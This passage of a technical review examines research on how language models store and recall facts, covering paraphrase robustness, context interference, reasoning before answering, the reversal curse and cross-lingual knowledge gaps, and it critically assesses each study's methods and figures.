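GPT-3.5 gave about three more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones per hundred questions. When it answered, it was right 15% of the time, down from 19%. The simplest explanation is that the longer prompt made it more likely to guess, and an instruction to give a best guess might have produced the same gain. GPT-4.1 is the only promising case. Its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in errors. One such result out of seven is weak evidence that self-paraphrasing recovers stored facts.

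### Paraphrases selected to cause failure

GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrases were not meant to make the other models fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, specifically to write paraphrases that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

During training, the paraphraser rewrites a question that another model has answered correctly, and that model then answers the new version. The reward is zero if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides that the meaning has changed. In the second stage of training, it is also zero if the answer is still correct. Otherwise, the reward is higher for a more serious error and for a wording unlike the paraphraser's other attempts.

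Yu and colleagues then paraphrased questions that various models had answered correctly and counted how often the models now got them wrong. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% of these questions wrong when given a single paraphrase, and 26.0% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. Other models did far worse, with figures of 38% and 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35% and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

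These rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's wording would lead to a wrong answer, because the paraphraser is instructed to use "confusing stylistic patterns", with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions. Much of the effect comes from the instructions alone. When DeepSeek-V3, which had no training for the task, followed them, one paraphrase per question was enough to turn 51% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers on TruthfulQA into wrong ones, compared with 46% for the trained paraphraser.

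Faghih and colleagues used the same model and benchmark, so the results can be roughly compared. With their ordinary paraphrases, Qwen 2.5 7B gave more than one label across the wordings for 42% of the questions it had first answered correctly. With only five of the selected paraphrases, it gave at least one wrong answer for 86%.

Selection also makes the check on meaning less reliable. A paraphraser that earns a reward whenever the judge approves and the answer is wrong will learn to produce paraphrases that the judge approves by mistake, and DeepSeek-V3 was the main judge of meaning in both training and testing. Yu and colleagues had graduate students check the paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions. The students accepted 83% of the first paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% on the full benchmark. These similar rates do not show whether the students and the judge would accept the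 same paraphrases. If their disagreements are concentrated among the paraphrases that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the true failure rates could be noticeably lower.

Even so, the selected paraphrases seem to reveal a real weakness. The ones that caused failures were similar in length and grammatical complexity to the ones that didn't, so long or convoluted wording alone doesn't explain the failures. The selected paraphrases are also the right test for a company that promises the same answer to every version of a question.

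### Changing the context instead of the question

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. They then put responses attributed to several AI systems in front of each question, all giving the same plausible but wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

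This large drop came from giving the model false evidence about the answer, without changing the question. When asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always said Marcelo Viana until the supposed peers named Jacob Palis. A person who correctly remembered Viana might also give way if everyone else in the room said Palis, but that wouldn't mean they had never known the answer. The result shows that a model can change its answer under social pressure even when all its earlier samples agreed. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can recall the fact when the question is neutrally reworded.

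Xu and colleagues also tried to predict which facts would hold up. Their idea is that a well-founded answer should come with correct answers to related questions, which they call neighbours. If $\hat p(q)$ is the share of samples that answer question $q$ correctly, the score for a target question $q^*$ with $m$ neighbours is

$$S = \hat p(q^*) \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p(q_i) \right)^{1/m}.$$

For the Oasis fact, suppose a model names the club in 90% of samples. On the neighbour questions, it always answers correctly that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis were from there, but it gets the decade of the gig right only half the time. The score is 0.9 × (1 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71. If the model always got one neighbour question wrong, the score would be zero, however well it did on the others.

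In one case, the model always correctly said that a railroad in Waldo County, Maine, started in the city of Belfast, but it also said that Belfast was not in Waldo County. When a prompt claimed that "verified records" placed Burnham Junction in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

Facts with high scores held up better. Xu and colleagues took facts that the Qwen 3 model had answered perfectly at first and compared the top and bottom 35% by score, under milder interference than in the first experiment. Accuracy fell to 82% for the high scorers and 71% for the low scorers, and three other models also showed gaps of about ten points. The neighbours themselves may not explain this difference, because the high-scoring facts were also better known, with a median popularity of about 7 on a ten-point scale against 4 for the others. A fact that appears often in the training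 data would probably have a high score and hold up under interference, whether or not one causes the other.

The low scorers also recovered much of the loss after a second message instructing the model to reconsider. For the same Qwen 3 model, their accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. The model could clearly still produce many of the correct answers it had first abandoned.

### What one correct paraphrase shows

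GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions, they measured a best-case accuracy of 49.2% and a strict accuracy of 25.0%. The model correctly answered a paraphrase of about a fifth of the questions it had first failed. These figures don't show how many of those answers came from stored facts and how many were lucky guesses.

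Lucky guesses seem to be rare on SimpleQA. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with reasoning on, attempted 62% of the original questions and got almost all of them wrong. The extra chances from the paraphrases raised its accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.2%. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy rose from 21% to 35%. Many TruthfulQA questions have only a few plausible answers, so a model that alternates between a misconception and its denial will often be right at least once. Best-case accuracy is therefore much better evidence of stored facts on SimpleQA than on TruthfulQA.

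GPT-4.1 probably guesses better than a tiny model does, because it knows more about which answers are plausible. A rough calculation shows why the number of correct answers matters. Suppose a model that has stored the Oasis fact but struggles to recall it is right on 30% of wordings, a model guessing from a list of Manchester bands is right on 5%, and each wording is an independent try. With ten wordings, the chance of exactly one correct answer is 12% for the first model and 32% for the second. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, one correct answer in ten would favour guessing by more than two to one, while four would favour storage by about 200 to one.

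Real paraphrases are not independent, so the actual odds would probably be less extreme. But best-case accuracy counts one success the same as four, so it leaves out the most useful part of the evidence, the number of successes.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that some best-case successes depend on mere variation. They trained Qwen 3 8B to give the correct answer to many paraphrases of a question, then tested it on new questions with up to eight paraphrases each. On SimpleQuestions, strict accuracy rose from 6.1% to 16.9% and average accuracy from 21.2% to 26.4%, but best-case accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Best-case accuracy also fell on a second set of questions and with paraphrases from three other models. Training may have damaged a few stored facts, but best-case accuracy could also fall without any forgetting, because a model that gives the same answer to every wording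 has fewer chances to be right by accident.

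## Stored facts that some questions fail to bring out

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. Suppose one model has stored 60 facts out of 100 and recalls all of them, while another has stored 95 and recalls 60. Both score 60%, but the first needs more parameters or training data, while the second needs a better way to recall the facts it has already stored.

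Calderon and colleagues built a test to separate facts a model lacks, which they call "empty shelves", from facts it has stored but can't access, which they call "lost keys". They conclude that the strongest models now fail mainly because of lost keys. Their evidence that recall often fails is good, but their scoring rule probably makes the problem look larger than it is.

### Ten tasks for each fact

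Calderon and colleagues started with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out suitable facts, wrote questions about them, and used Google Search to reject any question with more than one possible answer. If one question failed, the whole fact was out. The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each:

- Two tasks test encoding with the start of the article, like the two prompts about Love and Money's bassist.
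- Four questions test recall without the article. Two are direct and two are reversed, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English.
- Four multiple-choice tasks repeat those questions with the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones.

They ran 13 models from Google and OpenAI on every task, with thinking switched on and off, and drew eight samples each time at temperature 1, producing about 4.5 million replies. "Thinking" means the usual reasoning tokens for models trained to reason before they answer, and an instruction to reason step by step for the others.

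Calderon and colleagues then use their definitions of encoded and known facts to sort the facts into five profiles:

- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
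- Inference without encoding: the model fails both encoding tasks but knows the fact with thinking.

The last profile never covers more than about 3% of facts. The table shows the other four profiles for some of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
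| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts from Wikipedia, which they chose partly because models were likely to have stored them. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Encoding rates for more obscure facts could be much lower.

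Calderon and colleagues' figures for Google's Gemma 3 family suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they store. The 1B model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. These figures don't seem to fit their conclusion that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. Recall failures were more common in larger models as a share of all facts only because the smallest model had encoded so few facts that it could fail to recall.

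Another problem is that some of the gap between encoding and recall must come from the scoring rule. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, a gap of 33 points, even though all six are equally hard. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real tasks about the same fact are not independent.

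### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern. The researchers infer that models have stored rare facts but often fail to recall them.

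The scoring rule could produce this pattern too. If the imaginary model had a 93% chance of passing each task for popular facts and 77% for rare ones, its encoding rates would be almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its recall would be about 40 points lower for rare facts. Questions about rare facts are clearly harder to answer, but the two gaps don't show that rarity affects recall more than storage, because the rule widens the recall gap and narrows the encoding gap.

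The comparison between direct and reversed questions is fairer, since both have to meet the same standard. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, which could favour the direct ones. But the difference remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

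On multiple-choice questions, the difference mostly disappeared. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have linked the two entities in both directions and only fail to recall the link.

This doesn't follow, because the options let the model answer without recalling the fact in reverse. One reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again, and the options include Love and Money. A model that can only go from a band to its bassist could consider each option in turn and choose the one for which it recalls Paterson. It could also rule out Friends Again, another of the options, from the question alone. The result still shows that the model has stored the fact in at least one direction, which an open question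 can fail to reveal.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split in a model trained further on a specialist subject. The model's score on TriviaQA, a test with open questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This is consistent with a loss of recall rather than of stored facts, but the evidence is only indirect because the tests cover different facts.

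Wording had no such effect on average. Calderon and colleagues compared the version of each question that stayed close to the article with a conversational one, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?", for 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of tasks. None of the 104 differences were significant after a correction for the number of tests. The tests compare success rates over the whole benchmark, so they don't rule out the offsetting changes on single questions that Faghih and colleagues found.

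### Thinking before answering

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced its gap between the two from 9 points to 2. (The profiles slightly overstate the total benefit, because a fact that the model recalls directly stays in that category even if thinking leads to a wrong answer.)

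The gains are surprising because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

One possible explanation is that thinking just makes the answers more varied. A model that was wrong in all eight samples might then be right in two by chance. More questions would get at least one correct answer, but the model would not become reliably correct. In the models trained to think, reliability rose as well, so variety can't be the main cause. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, more questions got at least one correct answer with thinking, but fewer were answered correctly consistently. Variety may well be the explanation for these models.

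Another possibility is that the model infers the answer from other stored facts. A third is that thinking makes the fact itself easier to recall. Calderon and colleagues favour easier recall, pointing out that thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, far below the rate for encoded ones. But a model that has stored one fact from an article has probably stored others from it too, so inference would also work better for encoded facts. They acknowledge part of this objection, and prefer easier recall mainly because it is the simpler explanation for questions that take one step, which seems reasonable but not conclusive.

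Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked at how thinking could make recall easier. They asked three models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. With up to 100 samples per question, all three models found the correct answer to more questions when they reasoned first. On SimpleQA Verified, the share nearly doubled for Qwen 3 32B. The gains were no larger on questions labelled as needing several steps. (The gains are compatible with the lower consistency across paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues found when the same Qwen model reasoned, because reasoning can bring a correct answer within reach without making it reliable.)

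They propose two mechanisms. The first, a computational buffer, is that each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the token says. To test this, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length:

| Text before the answer | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
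| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the benefit didn't come only from putting the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The other mechanism is factual priming, in which the model recalls related facts that then make the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed statements that gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model at first gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly after seeing a list of the first nine. (This case may owe as much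 to continuing a sequence as to priming.)

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to the recalled facts, based on results with many samples per question. But users normally get a single answer, and for single answers in the table, meaningless text alone produced more than three quarters of the improvement.

Priming is also risky because the model may recall something false. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues looked at different attempts at the same question.

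Models may not yet use thinking well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions and found that they reason in the way that best helps recall only when a prompt tells them to think step by step. They don't need this prompt for mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers improved their recall.

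### How training ties a fact to its context

Experiments from 2023 suggest why a model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. The researchers used small or now outdated models, but they controlled the training data, which is impossible with a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about fictional people. Some documents gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and others gave the description first. Each type had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order.

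When the training text gave the description before the name, the model produced the right name in 96.7% of tests that prompted it with the description. When the text gave the name first, the model scored 0% on the same kind of test and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and more paraphrases in the same order made no difference. The model could still reverse a statement that appeared in its prompt, so it didn't lack the logical ability.

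Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts, giving GPT-4 ten attempts at each question. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often GPT-4's training data stated these facts in each order. The model may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

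The effect depends partly on the training method. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the model GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversed questions by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the names themselves. The 9-point gap in GPT-5 is far smaller than the original experiment's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wikipedia and other sources often state the same fact in both orders.

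Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied variety in the training text. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies with six facts about each, always in the same order, from date of birth to place of work. They trained a small model on all the biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half:

| Biographies in training, per person | Correct answers |
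|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, in the same order | 41% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled into five orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, with sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

In the first case the model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but could answer hardly any questions about them. Making the model larger and showing it each biography more than a thousand times didn't help.

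Allen-Zhu and Li then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations, at different points in each biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, university and degree worked at this company, without linking the company to the person's name. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

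The table suggests that order mattered more than wording, although people often summarise this result as showing the value of paraphrases. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) similarly found in another small model that shuffling the sentences was crucial, and that some variety of wording was also necessary. A fixed order probably does harm because it lets the model predict each fact from the ones before it.

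Training on questions and answers can also make facts accessible. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A model trained on the internet sees many questions and answers and many varied descriptions of the same people, so it should do much better than these small models. If the same weakness remains, it is most likely to affect the rare facts in WikiProfile, which probably appear in few texts.

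### Does completing the passage prove storage?

The conclusion that leading models have stored nearly all of these facts depends on the two encoding tasks. Both give the model a long passage from the article, so it might infer the answer from the passage without having stored the fact.

Models can complete text that they have not memorised. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of completions that models still produced after matching text was removed from their training data. Many continue a pattern, such as a list of dates or the letters of the alphabet. Another continues a numbered list of American presidents, which a model could assemble from facts it had learned elsewhere.

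The name of Love and Money's bassist isn't a pattern of this kind. Calderon and colleagues also tried to remove facts that a model could guess. For example, they rejected a passage that says the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg and stops before "South Africa", because a model could guess the country from the city. Only 36% of the candidate facts passed these checks.

However, the checks relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement of what was guessable, and its instructions set a fairly low standard for what counted as hard to guess. One example of a suitable fact is that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the first modern Olympics. The passage says that the stadium is in Athens and held opening and closing ceremonies after a refurbishment, so anyone who knows that the first modern Olympics took place in Athens could guess the fact. Another accepted example is the name of the horror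 actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller", and someone who had never heard the song could reasonably guess Vincent Price.

Models could pass some encoding tasks by guessing. But the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed one for only 14% of the facts, including any it had stored, so most of the answers are not obvious from the passage. GPT-5 has far more background knowledge and would guess better, but guessing seems very unlikely to explain most of its 95%. Testing models on articles about events after their training ended would check this directly, because any success would have to come from inference.

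A model may have stored something other than the fact needed to answer a question. In the experiment with one biography per person, the small model could complete the sentence about a person's employer perfectly, and would have passed the encoding task. But it had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person, and no amount of later training on questions fixed this. "Lost keys" is a misleading name for such a case, because the model can retrieve the employer only from the passage.

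*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models organise stored facts at least partly by the format of the task, so a model may draw on different stored knowledge when it completes a sentence than when it answers a question. If so, some apparent failures to recall a fact are really failures to store it in the form the question needs.

A much smaller hint would leave less room for inference than a whole passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. To account for the help any first token gives, it compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that begin the same type of answer and were equally likely beforehand.

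Thinking provides another check on whether a model has stored the facts in WikiProfile, because the model has to answer without the passage. GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of the facts directly. With thinking, it could answer all four questions about most of these (21.5% of all the facts), so it evidently had either the fact or enough related knowledge to reconstruct it reliably. The doubts about storage apply mainly to the other 12%, which GPT-5 could complete in the passage but could not recall even with thinking.

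## Asking in another language

A Hebrew or Japanese version of the Boardwalk question might have no words in common with the English one, not even the club's name. A model that learned the fact from English text may therefore be less accurate when asked in other languages, a difference called the cross-lingual gap.

A translated test alone can't measure the gap, because the model may have read the same fact separately in several languages. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that were probably available in only one language. They selected Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages and had Google's Gemini write a question from each. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added missing context, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about "Survivor". The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

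One of their examples is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Meister had an article only in the German Wikipedia, so a model that can name him in Korean has probably carried the fact over from German. (This is an approximation, since a Korean website could mention him too.)

### How large the gap is

ECLeKTic's main score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source article's language and the test language. In early 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 41.6%. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) later tested five newer models, which more recent ones have since replaced.

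| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 9 points lower outside the source language, and GPT-5 scored 6 points lower. Subtracting the last column from each of the other two shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only in the source language in about 16% of cases and only in the other language in about 8%. Those 8% would be surprising if the model could reach each fact only through its source language. Lucky guesses and grading errors may explain some of them, and random variation between samples would also produce such cases.

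Faulty translations make the gap look larger than it is. Piratla and colleagues found that the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival had translated the name as "Rock Cellar", and that restoring the name fixed the error. They also found that their LLM grader made slightly more mistakes outside English. If Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one in twenty of its correct answers to these two problems, they would account for 3.4 points, more than a third of its gap. A grader that wrongly accepted answers would make the gap look smaller, but a bad translation can hardly raise a model's score.

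### Separate stores or unrecognised names

One explanation is that models store facts separately for each language. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, call these stores silos. They report that several models could say in Arabic, but not in English, that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia. Across 13 languages, Llama 3 70B got 2.4% of questions wrong when the answer was the country associated with the language of the question, and 9.9% wrong otherwise.

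This comparison exaggerates the gap. Every Arabic question in the favoured group has the answer "Saudi Arabia", so a model that tends to guess Saudi Arabia whenever it reads Arabic would do well without knowing anything about Al Shashai. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested only at temperature zero, so their results can't distinguish a missing fact from a correct answer that was only slightly less likely than the one the model gave.

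Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, found a similar problem with true-or-false tests. Llama 3.1 8B accepted most Korean statements, whether true or false. It accepted 88% of true statements in Korean and 80% in English, which made it seem to know more in Korean, but it rejected only 25% to 30% of false statements in Korean, compared with 67% to 76% in English.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, translated multiple-choice exam questions and their answer options into a random mixture of five languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. They attribute this drop to a "crosslingual knowledge barrier", but their other tests suggest that part of it comes from a tendency to avoid options in a different language. Models scored lowest when only the correct option was in another language,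 and they scored higher than in plain English when only a wrong option was.

In a cleaner experiment, Chua and colleagues trained models in English on facts about invented authors, then asked about them in several languages. The models did best in English, but they had also done so before the training. Further training on mixed-language text narrowed gaps of this kind, even when the text came from general Wikipedia articles. Unrelated text can't teach a model the facts being tested, so this is evidence that the models had already stored at least some of those facts but had trouble retrieving them.

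A less drastic explanation is that the model stores the fact once but doesn't recognise the name in another script. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed the answers of five open reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a similar benchmark. After they adjusted for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question, a script shared by the source and question languages raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. After they also accounted for script, sharing a language family, or even the same language, made no significant difference.

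Goldman and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model answered every question correctly in Indonesian that it had answered correctly in German, though there were only 16 German questions. Indonesian is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Of the questions the model answered correctly in Portuguese, it answered only 23.5% correctly in Japanese. Script may matter partly because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, which makes the translated question harder for anyone.

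To test the role of names, Bandarkar and colleagues began the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. Compared with the same opening without the name, this raised the largest Qwen 3 model's accuracy on questions that crossed scripts from 26.1% to 28.6%. Its accuracy on questions in the same script stayed at 32.7%. Adding the name therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the two groups of questions for this model, and less for the other two models they tested.

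Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints. It scored 34.5% without hints, 35.3% when told it could use knowledge from other languages, 41.4% when told the source language, and 47.4% when also given the article's title. The title can give away the answer, as with the German article about Brad Pitt's voice actor, which is titled "Tobias Meister". Naming the language reveals much less, so the gain from it suggests that the model had stored some of the facts it had failed to give.

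### The same best answer with less confidence

Piratla and colleagues propose a different explanation: the model favours the same answer in both languages but is less sure of it in one. They treat every way of writing an answer, in any language, as a single answer, and describe the model's scores as a direction multiplied by a scale. The direction $\vec z$ is a list of numbers, of total length 1, that gives the relative scores of the answers. The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model favours the higher ones. In the source language, the probability of answer $i$ is

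$$P_s(i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_s z_{s,i}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_s z_{s,j}}}.$$

When users ask a question in another language, unbiased error changes only the scale, usually to a smaller value $\alpha_t$. Biased error also changes the direction, and a different answer ranks first.

The table shows invented numbers for the question about Oasis's first gig, asked in English and Hebrew. The scale in Hebrew is half that in English, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

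| Answer | English | Hebrew, unbiased error | Hebrew, biased error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| The Haçienda | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| The International | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The Roadhouse | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An experimenter who draws one answer in each language will find that they agree 36% of the time with unbiased error and 25% with biased error, which is hard to tell apart. But if the experimenter draws many answers and takes the most common one, English will settle on the Boardwalk. Hebrew will also settle on the Boardwalk if the error is unbiased, and on the Haçienda if it is biased. Agreement therefore rises towards 100% in one case and falls to zero in the other. (Lowering the temperature should have the same effect, but Piratla and colleagues found that it can change which answer comes first, so they drew ten samples instead.)

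The model also gives a lower limit on confidence in the second language. Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the probabilities of the top answer in the source language and the other language, $m$ the number of possible answers, and $\gamma = \alpha_t/\alpha_s$, a number above 0 and at most 1. If the error is unbiased, then

$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1+(m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-p_s}{p_s}\right)^{\gamma}}.$$

This follows from the ratio of each wrong answer's probability to the top answer's. In the source language, these ratios add up to $(1-p_s)/p_s$. Changing the scale raises each ratio to the power $\gamma$, which increases the smallest ratios by the largest factor. The new total is largest when all the wrong answers are equally likely, and this worst case gives the limit. In the Oasis example, with $m = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 0.435, just below the actual 0.44.

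Piratla and colleagues conclude that a model very sure of an answer in the source language must also be sure of it in others. But when there are many possible answers, this holds only if the model is extremely confident. With 1,000 possible answers and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, a model that is 99% sure in one language could be only 24% sure in the other.

They found that the model's answers in the two languages agreed more often when it was more confident in the source language, as the theory predicts. But the silo explanation also predicts this, because a model is likely to be most confident about well-known facts, which it has probably read in several languages.

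### What the 90% figure means

Piratla and colleagues estimate from their experiments that the error is unbiased in about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on a mixed-language multiple-choice test like that of Chua and colleagues.

For ECLeKTic, they turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of ten replies in the source language, did the same for the replies in the other eleven languages, and measured the distance between the two averages. They counted the error as unbiased if this distance was about as small as the typical distance between correct answers to the same question.

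But different answers can have very similar embeddings, as two nearby years or two similar surnames might. Averaging over eleven languages can also cancel out errors in different directions. Averaging more replies did shrink the distance, but this would happen even if the errors were biased, because averaging removes random noise in either case, so only the distance that remains at the end is informative.

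The 95% figure is too high for a different reason. When the most probable option differs between the two languages, the formula counts only the difference in probability for the source language's top option, rather than a full mismatch. If that option has a probability of 0.6 in one language and 0.3 in the other, the disagreement counts as 0.3.

A bigger problem with both figures is that they are shares of all questions, not of the gap. Many questions have no gap to explain, because the model is right in both languages or wrong in both. The five models lost between 4 and 13 points outside the source language, so biased error in 10% of cases could in principle cause most of that loss. The estimates show that a model usually favours similar answers in different languages, but they don't show that variance causes 90% of the gap.

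A better test uses the questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of ECLeKTic, because exact matching replaces both the embeddings and the LLM grader. With ten samples, accuracy in the other languages rose, and for three of the four models shown it was no longer significantly below accuracy in the source language. This is good evidence that variance causes some of the gap, but with only about 70 such questions, the test could miss a real difference of several points.

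Piratla and colleagues also added translations of the question to the prompt, in five other languages that don't use the source language's script. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy outside the source language rose from 58.9% to 63.7%, and the gap narrowed from 9 points to 3. GPT-5's gap fell from 6 points to 3. They take this as further support for the variance explanation, but the translations also give the model several spellings of an unfamiliar name, so the gains fit either explanation.

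Translating the question into English first raised DeepSeek-R1's main score from 23.7% to 36.2%, about the same as adding five translations did (35.7%). But adding translations lowered the scores of four out of six models on questions that originated in Hebrew or Indonesian and crossed between low-resource languages. GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. This subset of questions is small, and the benchmark supplied the translations, which users would have to produce themselves.

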